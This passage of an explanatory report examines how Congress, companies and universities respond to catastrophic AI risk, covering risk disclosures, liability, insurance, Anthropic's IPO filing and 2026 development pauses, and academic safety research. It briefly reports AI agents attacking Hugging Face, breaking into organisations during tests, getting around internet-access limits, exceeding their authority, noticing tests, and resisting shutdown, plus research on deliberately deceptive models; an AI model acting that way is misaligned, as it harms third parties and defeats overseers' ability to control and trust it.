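A filibuster is the Senate practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate on it. Sponsors could win four Republican votes, since Hawley and Kennedy have both sponsored AI bills and Cruz has spoken of common ground. Overriding a veto would be far harder, because dozens of Republicans would have to defy a president of their own party on a subject he cares about. Sponsors could attach a measure to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, or wait for him to change his mind. According to National Law Review, the Republicans' poor results might make the administration more willing to compromise.

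The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Some want a federal agency to set technical standards, while others want AI companies to obtain a federal charter, much as banks do. Lawmakers disagree, too, about whether federal rules should replace state ones. Republicans who would accept a federal law often want it to replace state laws so that companies face a single set of rules. Most Democrats would rather let states go further than the federal law, since they have little reason to trade California's law for a weaker one.

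Lawmakers have perhaps a year before the 2028 presidential race takes up their attention. The leaders of both parties in the House already support using this year's defence bill to limit chip exports to China. National Law Review says such limits and rules on children's safety online have the best chance of becoming law. Either could pass without requiring an American company to test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour.

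## How seriously do businesses take AI risk, and what moves them?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so American companies mostly decide for themselves how much care to take. Many more of them use AI than build it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96 of the world's 100 largest listed companies use AI in their work or products and 13 develop general-purpose models. A bank that buys an AI system has to decide which tasks to trust it with, while a developer has to decide whether to build a more capable system at all.

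### What companies tell their investors

American listed companies must describe in their annual reports any material risks, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* reports that the share of large American companies in the S&P 500 index naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. The Conference Board is a research group whose members are mostly large companies.

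Most of the risks they describe are ordinary business ones. In the previous edition, from October 2025, 38% of companies mentioned damage to their reputation and 20% mentioned cybersecurity (Carrier Management, 2025). A company might fear that a faulty chatbot will embarrass it in front of customers, leak their data or treat some of them unfairly. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) points out that lawyers also write these passages defensively, because shareholders can sue over a risk that the company left out. Part of the rise may therefore come from lawyers following one another's filings rather than from greater concern about AI.

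For *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to classify every passage about AI in 9,821 British annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what they considered a substantive disclosure, one that described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. They give "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" as an example of boilerplate.

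Jaworski and Sutton sorted the risks into ten categories, including competition, cybersecurity, regulation and national security. None covers catastrophe or loss of control. To check the list, they had the model create its own labels for 96 passages, and all of them fitted into the ten categories. British companies do not seem to write about catastrophe much, although a sample this small could easily miss a rare concern, and the model's categories often differed from a human reader's.

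Saeri and colleagues, who also ran the Delphi study of AI experts, looked directly for mentions of the gravest risks. They searched 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it |
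|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 4% |
| AI systems pursuing the wrong goals | 2% |
| Competition between developers or states | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

Almost a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts in the Delphi study considered most severe than other risks. Even among the 13 developers of general-purpose models, only two acknowledged that AI systems might pursue the wrong goals, while 11 acknowledged discrimination. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the sample because neither had yet gone public. A company can manage a risk well without publishing anything about it, although outsiders then have no way to know.

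A supermarket may be sensible to say nothing about loss of control, since it can do almost nothing to prevent it. It can do more about the consequences, for example by planning for its AI supplier suddenly having to switch a model off. Such planning matters most in companies that run vital services. Jaworski and Sutton found that British energy and data infrastructure companies disclosed AI risk less often than companies in other critical sectors, and that when companies named their suppliers, they mostly named a few large ones, led by Microsoft.

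### Boards and risk rankings

Most surveys of company boards come from consultancies that sell advice on AI, so they have some interest in finding boards unprepared. SC Media reports that 35% of boards had formally made AI part of their oversight, according to a 2025 survey of directors by the accounting firm PwC. *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (Currier, 2026) cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that 39% of the boards of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, had any form of AI oversight. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), by the consultancy Protiviti, draws on a survey of 772 directors and executives run with BoardProspects, a recruitment network.

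These surveys asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. They also don't distinguish boards that discuss AI's dangers from boards that discuss how to make money from it. Protiviti advertised its survey with the finding that boards which regularly discuss AI get better returns from it.

Risk rankings are a little more informative because they make executives compare AI with other worries. The research firm Gartner asked 308 risk managers, auditors and senior executives about emerging risks, and four of the top five concerned AI, according to Help Net Security's *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (2026). The top risk was the use of AI to discover security flaws faster than companies can fix them, and the second was shocks to energy supplies. The other three were misjudging what AI can deliver, losing customers to rivals that use it better, and having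 staff who aren't ready for it.

A company can respond to all of the last three by getting better at using AI, and to the fear of rivals by using more of it. In another Gartner survey, 64% of board members said companies should take more technology risk to reward their shareholders. The same concern can therefore lead executives to rank AI among their top worries and to speed up their use of it.

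### The company's loss and everyone else's

Companies tend to report the risks that threaten their own finances, and they have a similar incentive when choosing which risks to reduce. Limited liability strengthens this incentive, because if a company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose only what they invested.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can delay a new model to make it safer. The delay would cost $2 billion in profit and cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. A catastrophe would do $2 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company.

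| Invented example | Expected loss that the delay avoids | Cost of the delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the world | 0.5% × $2 trillion = $10 billion | $2 billion | Gain of $8 billion |
| For the shareholders | 0.5% × $100 billion = $0.5 billion | $2 billion | Loss of $1.5 billion |

The delay's benefit to the world is five times its cost, but the shareholders would be better off without it. If the damage were $20 trillion, the world would gain ten times as much from the delay, but the shareholders would still not want it because they could lose only $100 billion. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness of liability law in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem.

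Competition widens the gap. If customers would switch to a competitor during the delay, the delay might cost shareholders $4 billion instead of $2 billion. The world doesn't lose the extra $2 billion, because the competitor gains it. But if the competitor's model is just as dangerous, one company's delay also reduces the world's risk by less than the table shows.

In the example, the people who run the company care only about its shares. Real executives and their families would die with everyone else in the worst catastrophes, so executives have a stronger motive for caution than their shareholdings suggest. That motive is much weaker in an executive who believes a rival will build the same system anyway.

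### Why people build what they fear

Anthropic has made the best-known case for building a technology that its leaders call dangerous. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety among those at the forefront. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a second reason in 2023, which is that researchers can't study how an advanced model might deceive people unless they have one. Evan Hubinger was then designing a version of Claude that would lie on purpose, to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove the lying.

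The second reason justifies building a model for research but not selling it to millions of people, except as a way to pay for the research. Any company can give the first reason. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely on its own, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put safety first. Each company that joined the race to make it safer gave the others another competitor, so as more people act on the belief that powerful AI is coming regardless, its arrival becomes more likely.

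It is also hard to think of a danger so great that a company following the argument would stop, because a greater danger makes it more important for a careful company to lead. What a company gives up is therefore a better test of its sincerity than its use of the argument.

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, it had to describe its risks to investors. It devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to them and wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

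Much of Anthropic's filing describes danger as a business problem. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company wrote that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring reputational damage, a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Such filings are meant to describe risks to the business, so the wording is weak evidence of what the founders privately fear. Other passages are more candid than they had to be. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported from a draft that Anthropic admitted its models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

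Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in the draft, but said separately that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. That looks well below the third of research budgets recommended in the 2024 *Science* paper, though the two can't be compared exactly because computing power is only one part of a research budget.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate its research. The post also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Anthropic would still owe that money during a long pause, and would find it harder to earn without new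 models.

### What the developers did in 2026

The competition argument implies that a company would lose too much by stopping alone. Yet in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised not to go on to more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. It had already loosened parts of the policy by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection. The 2023 version had committed it to fully define the fourth level before that release, including tests that would give early warning. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not published those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the new one did include thresholds for the fourth level.

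In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a policy of delaying a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critics said the company had given up its most important commitment when it became expensive. In Anthropic's defence, a pause by one company does little good if a less careful one takes the lead, and a promise the company did not expect to keep would have misled everyone who relied on it. On either view, competition led Anthropic to rewrite its own safety rule, and no law prevented this.

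Yet Anthropic and OpenAI held back work later that year. The companies announced most of these decisions themselves, but the Wall Street Journal reported the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned training run of one type, until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
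| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into other organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools; the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent had got around limits on internet access; the new model had exceeded its authority in tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Main training of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of some advanced models | No incident, according to Amodei |

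These decisions refute the strictest version of the competition argument, since neither company waited for a law or an international agreement. But the companies gave up only weeks or months of progress on particular projects. The first three decisions also followed embarrassing failures. A developer whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it would have reason to pause even if it did not care whether humanity survived.

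Anthropic's delay of 30 November is better evidence of restraint because no accident forced it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

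However, smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had released improved versions of its top models three weeks earlier. Anthropic may also have been ahead, since thezvi judged in the autumn that it clearly had the best model on offer. Its February policy still allows for delay in that situation. Waiting would be much harder for a company that was behind when nothing had yet gone wrong.

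### Insurance and liability

An insurer can make a company care about losses it would otherwise ignore. In the developer's example, suppose the law required the company to carry insurance for $500 billion of damage. If the insurer charged a fair price, the delay would cut the premium by 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion. That is more than the $2 billion the delay costs, so shareholders would now want the delay.

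Insurers have improved safety this way before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Boilers exploded often enough then to give it a record to learn from. But Anthropic told investors that insurers have no such history for AI and may lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to Pravda.ru's *Anthropic S-1 Warns of AI Existential Risks and Shutdown Resistance*. No insurer could tell whether a six-week delay had halved the danger, and none could pay out $500 billion.

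Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. From January 2026, insurers could use standard wording drafted by the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from ordinary liability cover. Insurers fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

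An insurance exclusion can change how a company behaves. A hospital that learns its policy no longer covers a chatbot's mistakes may test the chatbot more carefully or not buy it. But the hospital can only pay for losses until it goes bankrupt, so the exclusion encourages it to avoid moderate-sized lawsuits but does nothing about a catastrophe.

Governments can cover risks that private insurers won't. In 1957, American insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each nuclear power plant, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. The law helped to get plants built, but it also meant their owners would not pay the full cost of a disaster. A government could require AI companies to accept inspections and safety standards in return for similar protection, as the United States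 did with nuclear power.

Lawsuits have already cost AI developers large sums. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Courts can deal with harms like this because the victims can be compensated and the company is able to pay. To extend liability beyond such cases, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that when a company causes a small accident that could easily have become a disaster too big to insure, courts should award extra damages for the disaster it risked. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might be a suitable case, but judges would have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe that never happened, and the experts advising them would disagree enormously about how likely it had been.

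### Investors

Investors are unlikely to punish a company for risking human extinction, because no investment would protect them from it. thezvi observed that Anthropic's shares and bonds would be worth the same if its AI killed everyone. Investors have better reason to care about smaller disasters. Pension funds that own shares in most large companies would lose far more from a $2 trillion catastrophe than the value of their stake in the developer that caused it. Such a fund should want the delay in the invented example, even though the developer's other shareholders would not.

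Funds would have little power to insist on it at Anthropic. One special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to the same newsletter, so investors can't outvote them to get either more caution or faster releases. Anthropic's restraint therefore depends largely on what a few founders believe.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay of 30 November. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the shares were up 8% that day, although Amodei had called the delays costly. Investors may have expected safer models to sell better, or the shares may have risen for another reason. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which, but it gives other chief executives less excuse to say that investors would never forgive them for slowing down.

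Officials who protect investors have a narrower concern. David Woodcock, enforcement director of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, said in October that he mainly wanted companies to be accurate about AI "so that investors know what they're getting into". National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) explains that the pressing question is whether enormous investments in AI will ever make a profit. A developer can satisfy Woodcock by describing a danger honestly while continuing to create it.

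### Regulators and disclosure rules

Since 2024 the Bank of England has expected many large banks to keep a list of the models they rely on, have them checked independently and make a senior manager responsible for them. A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published that year shows why this is needed. In it, 46% of financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and many had bought it from another company.

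British regulators can also set standards for technology companies that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. These powers are suited to failures that stop payments or expose bank accounts to hackers. They would not give the Bank of England a say in whether a developer trains a more capable model, and a bank could comply fully without doing anything about the risk of losing control of AI.

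Rules that require disclosure reach more companies, and some evidence suggests they change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that after Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. They want similar rules for AI. Every large company would have to report a few risks, companies in vulnerable industries would report extra ones, and some companies would report others that their role makes them responsible for. A bank would have to report on fraud, for example, and a developer on whether its models might pursue the wrong goals.

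Emissions are easier to report than AI risk because a company can measure them in tonnes, and cutting them may save money on fuel. A duty to name a risk could produce more boilerplate. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 already describe some measure against AI risk, but they rarely explain which risk it addresses. Saeri and colleagues would require companies to link each measure to a risk, so that an outsider could judge whether the measure works.

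### When companies ask for rules

Companies that want to be careful have a good reason to ask for regulation, since a law also binds their competitors. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, and regulators who could block a model's training or release. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, IANS reported. Anthropic has chosen to try a wait of only 14 days on its own, which gives a rough idea of how much less restraint its chief executive is willing to practise alone than he thinks is wise.

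Other businesses have asked for less regulation, or for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, urged the European Union to postpone parts of the AI Act by two years. The EU has since delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later, though it kept the duties for frontier models.

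American climate policy shows what can happen when businesses ask to be regulated. In 2007 General Electric, DuPont and several other large companies joined environmental groups in asking Congress for a mandatory limit on greenhouse gases. They wanted to know the rules before they built power stations meant to last for decades. Their detailed proposals strongly influenced the House's 2009 climate bill, but BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the group early in 2010. Companies that support rules in general may withdraw once lawmakers spell out what the rules would cost them. A developer's support for AI regulation will mean more when its lobbyists have to say whether they want Congress to pass a particular bill.

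## How seriously do universities take AI risk, and what moves them?

Universities have fewer reasons than AI companies to neglect catastrophic risk. They have no shareholders and don't lose customers when a rival releases a better model. They also employ some of the best-known people to warn about the risk, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. A university can attend to the risk by researching it, teaching students about it or speaking about it as an institution.

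### The share of AI research on safety

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition, which Semafor reported in 2024, also estimated 2%.

ETO has since extended its count of safety articles to 2024. The table compares this count with ETO's count of all AI articles.

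| Country | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% |

Worldwide, the share is about 3%, calculated from rounded percentages. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that roughly 10% of AI research has a medical application. All these counts cover only articles in English, so the Chinese figure would be misleading if Chinese researchers tend to publish their safety work in Chinese.

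ETO's staff read a sample of articles and marked the ones about safety. They then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to label a much larger set, and trained a computer model on those labels. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. That includes research on driverless cars that misread signs in fog and lending programs that are biased against women. The definition usually leaves out research on public policy, and excludes an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much research addresses catastrophic risk, and is probably far too high.

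Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition that covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers, accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, based on their titles and abstracts. A second reading removed papers in which safety was only a side issue. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share was only 1.5% in 2023, so most of the growth followed the release of ChatGPT.

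A model from a different company matched 98% of the labels in the first sorting and 85% in the second, though chance alone would produce much of the second figure because most papers passed. One of the paper's authors then judged 131 labels on which the two models differed, and chose the original model's label 73% of the time. Many individual labels must be wrong, but it is hard to see how such errors could produce a thirteenfold rise.

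The paper also recorded each safety paper's main topic. These are the three largest topics and the four closest to the fears behind the public warnings:

| Topic | What researchers try to do | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what is happening inside a model | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people intend | 398 |
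| Scheming and deception | Find out whether a model misleads its overseers | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measure whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 11 |
| Control | Stop a model from doing harm even if it tries to | 2 |
| Biological risk | Keep AI from helping to make pathogens | 1 |

The bottom four rows total 28 of the 2,182 papers. This count understates the work, because a paper on interpretability that may be meant to catch a deceptive model still counts only as interpretability. Main conference programmes also leave out workshops, preprints and company reports, where a lot of research on deception and control appears. Even so, a student who read only papers from the leading conferences would rarely come across this research.

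The share of papers about safety doesn't measure how much effort or money goes into it, and nobody knows what the right share would be. Neither count separates universities from companies. By ETO's figures, 7% of Microsoft's AI articles were about safety, compared with 4% at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Companies choose what to publish, so this doesn't show that Microsoft cares more about safety, but it makes it harder to assume that universities lead.

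Silva thinks the growth of safety research has a downside. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because the model classified most work on social bias as ethics and did not count catastrophe alone as a social harm. But researchers who found that toxic-language filters penalise speakers of African American English also called this an ethical problem, although the filters are a safety measure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found little overlap between the two fields. Of the 6,442 papers it sorted by vocabulary, only 9.5% used terms from both.

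Safety research has not displaced ethics research, though. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share of the ten conferences' output stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

### The centres

Oxford had the first well-known university centre on the subject. In 2005 the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, directed by Nick Bostrom. Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. The centre helped to organise the 2015 conference that led to the first open letter on AI safety. Russell founded a centre for "human-compatible" AI at Berkeley in 2016.

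Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its own website, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from raising money or hiring starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a final report by Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, who wrote of "gradual suffocation" by the faculty.

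The faculty's side is less well known, because the university answered detailed questions with a short general statement. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, found that the institute had caused some of its own problems. Its staff travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty paying for a guest's phone card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The closure therefore isn't good evidence that Oxford objected to the subject. Cambridge's centre has survived, and former Oxford staff went on to influential work elsewhere. Jan Leike, for example, helped develop the training method behind today's chatbots.

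Universities are still founding centres, such as Carnegie Mellon's CoRe Safe AI, which does conceptual research on the dangers of future systems with funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Other academics have turned to independent institutes. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who had won the Fields Medal in July, announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute near San Francisco, unaffiliated with any university. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute will hold seminars like a mathematics department but skip peer review when speed matters. Researchers from cryptography and other fields lead another independent body, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which hopes to design systems with safety guarantees that people can analyse before the systems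 are used.

A new university institute for AI can have little to do with catastrophic risk. University College Dublin launched one in October 2026 to help researchers in fields such as medicine and farming use AI. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI engineers and researchers to advance discovery across humanities and the sciences* (2026), the institute will also examine AI's effects on society, and its director wants to study sustainability and the erosion of critical thinking. The announcement doesn't mention loss of control.

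### Teaching, cheating and student groups

Teaching is harder to measure than research, because universities do not register their courses in one place. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught a course on AI safety in autumn 2025, and Stanford has offered an introduction to the subject. Harvard and Stanford are rich American universities, so these examples do not show what computing students elsewhere are likely to learn.

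Over half of the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 wished the university had more classes on AI's future impact. This is some evidence that students want more teaching on AI risk, but Harvard is an unusual university, and students who want such classes may be thinking mainly about jobs.

Student groups have filled part of the gap. Students at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge, among others, run weekly reading groups on AI safety and help members find research projects. A course that organisers in Cambridge started in 2021 grew into BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that now teaches the subject online worldwide. Volunteers can start a reading group in a week without a curriculum committee's approval. But the groups mostly reach people who are already curious, can't award credit, and lose their organisers when they graduate. Several have also relied on the same philanthropic money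 as the research centres, so they are weaker evidence of what universities themselves consider important.

Universities have put far more visible effort into dealing with the AI their students already use. In early 2025 the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. The Guardian obtained records of almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI at British universities in 2023–24. Some universities bought software to detect AI-written essays, but Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched its detector off after calculating that, even with a 1% error rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers students submitted in a year.

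Other universities decided to buy AI. California State University agreed in 2025 to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for its students and staff. That is more than the $10.9 million that the US National Science Foundation, one of the main public funders of American research, awarded in 2023 in the first round of a programme on safe AI systems.

A university can reasonably deal with cheating first, because cheating happens every week, it makes degrees worth less, and nobody else will fix it. A vice-chancellor can do very little about a frontier model in California. That lack of influence is a better excuse for a university's leaders than for its computer science department, whose graduates may go on to build such models.

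### What holds academics back

One complaint about universities is that their administration is slow. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into their account. Ough also describes a COVID-19 forecasting project that gave up a philanthropic grant because the university found it too difficult to use the money to hire outside software engineers. In AI, a project delayed by a year may end up studying a model that nobody uses any more.

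AI researchers normally post their papers online before a conference accepts them, so peer review delays their careers more than the spread of their findings.

Research on AI risk also doesn't fit within a single department. A study of whether a model could help a terrorist might need a computer scientist, a biologist and a lawyer, whose departments have different ideas of good research. The Oxford institute was part of a philosophy faculty but ended up with many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Research that combines fields may also be harder to fund. Lindell Bromham and colleagues examined more than 18,000 applications to the Australian Research Council and reported in 2016 that the more fields a proposal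 combined, the less likely it was to win funding.

A lack of computing power limits academics more directly. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies' AI models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones by 2021. In a 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers, only about one in ten had access to Nvidia's H100, then among the most powerful chips for AI. Academics can't train a frontier model to see whether it becomes deceptive, but they can study smaller models that anyone may download, which is enough for much research on interpretability and red-teaming. That may be one reason those topics dominate the conferences. Another is that a paper with a score on a standard test is easier to get accepted. In Silva's sample, 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements.

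Companies also pay for a good deal of academic AI research. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2021 that more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. A professor who hopes for a second grant may avoid embarrassing the donor. But the leading AI companies say their technology could be catastrophic, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for safety research in late 2023. Company money seems more likely to steer academics towards problems the company wants solved than to keep them from studying AI risk, though donation records alone are not enough to establish this.

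AI companies also hire researchers who might otherwise work at universities. According to Stanford's AI Index, 41% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2011 and about the same share stayed in academia. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% stayed. This leaves universities with fewer supervisors as well as fewer researchers. It doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety research, because someone who leaves for a frontier developer gains access to its models, but the public loses a person who could criticise that developer without risking their job.

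The evidence that academics avoid catastrophic risk for fear of looking foolish is mostly anecdotal. A member of another Oxford department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for Bostrom's institute, but this remark is secondhand and concerns only one institute. Safety work in general does not appear to be cited less than other AI research. Between 2019 and 2024, American safety articles received 48 citations each on average, compared with 34 for all American AI articles. Those averages include topics such as driverless cars, so work on human extinction might still carry a stigma. The mathematicians' letter to the Royal Society did make the subject harder to ridicule.

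All of these obstacles existed in 2020, and most have since worsened. Safety research still grew quickly once researchers had powerful chatbots to experiment on. The obstacles probably affect which questions academics choose more than whether they work on safety.

### Why universities seldom speak as institutions

Individual professors have signed every major open letter on AI risk, but universities have not. Many universities believe they should stay out of public controversies. The best-known statement of this view is the University of Chicago's 1967 Kalven Report, which argued that a university needs independence from "political fashions, passions, and pressures" (quoted in The College Fix). On this view, a university should protect its members' freedom to criticise and leave the criticism to them.

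The principle became popular only recently. The *Institutional Statement Neutrality Database*, compiled by Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for neutrality policies, lists at least 148 North American institutions that had adopted one by the end of 2024. Only eight had one before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, according to Reason. In Britain, Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK universities publicly embrace ‘political neutrality’* (2026) reports that another campaign group found formal commitments at 18% of 178 universities. These totals depend on the method. Another American list had only 30 entries when The College Fix compared the two American lists, partly because it counted a university system with many campuses once.

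AI risk shows why it can be wise for university leaders to refrain from taking public positions. Experts disagree about the danger, and a university president usually knows no more about it than any other educated person. If she declared AI an emergency, a junior lecturer who thought the fears were exaggerated might hesitate to publish. Her statement would also add little to one from the university's own AI researchers.

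According to the American Association of University Professors, universities used neutrality during the Vietnam War to refuse students' demands, including demands about whether to send grades to draft boards, even though either sending or withholding them helped one side. Soucek (2026), in *The Institutional Neutrality Myth*, adds that some American universities adopted neutrality because state legislatures forced them to or the federal government attached conditions to their funding. Neutrality adopted under such pressure is hardly independent of politics. A university that buys chatbots for every student and takes research money from their makers has already taken a position of sorts on AI.

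Even strict neutrality allows exceptions. *Adoptions of an Official Position of Institutional Neutrality*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, says universities may speak on issues that "threaten the very mission of the university and its values of free inquiry". Human extinction would meet that test, but so would nuclear war, and if every possible catastrophe counted, the rule would restrict very little. The exception is easier to apply to more immediate issues, such as whether independent researchers can get access to frontier models.

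Neutrality policies can explain only a little of universities' silence about AI catastrophe, since few universities had one before late 2023 and those without one were silent too. These policies also don't prevent a university from asking a panel of its own experts to assess the evidence and publishing what they say, including any dissent.

National academies are freer than universities to take public positions, because advising governments is part of their job. In 2005 the academies of eleven countries, including Britain and the United States, jointly urged governments to act on climate change. They had decades of measurements and broad agreement among climate scientists to support them, which nobody has for AI catastrophe. Academies are also wary of disputes that divide their members. In 2025 the Royal Society resisted calls from some of its fellows to expel Elon Musk over his part in cutting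 American research funding, Times Higher Education reported.

### Signs of a change

A university commits itself most firmly when it spends its own money. A permanent professorship in AI control, funded from its ordinary budget, would bind it for decades, while a researcher on a donor's grant may be gone in three years. The Oxford institute was easy to close because its staff were on temporary contracts from the start. A required lecture course in a computing degree would also show more commitment than an optional seminar. Researchers could roughly count both kinds of course using Open Syllabus, a project that collects millions of course outlines.

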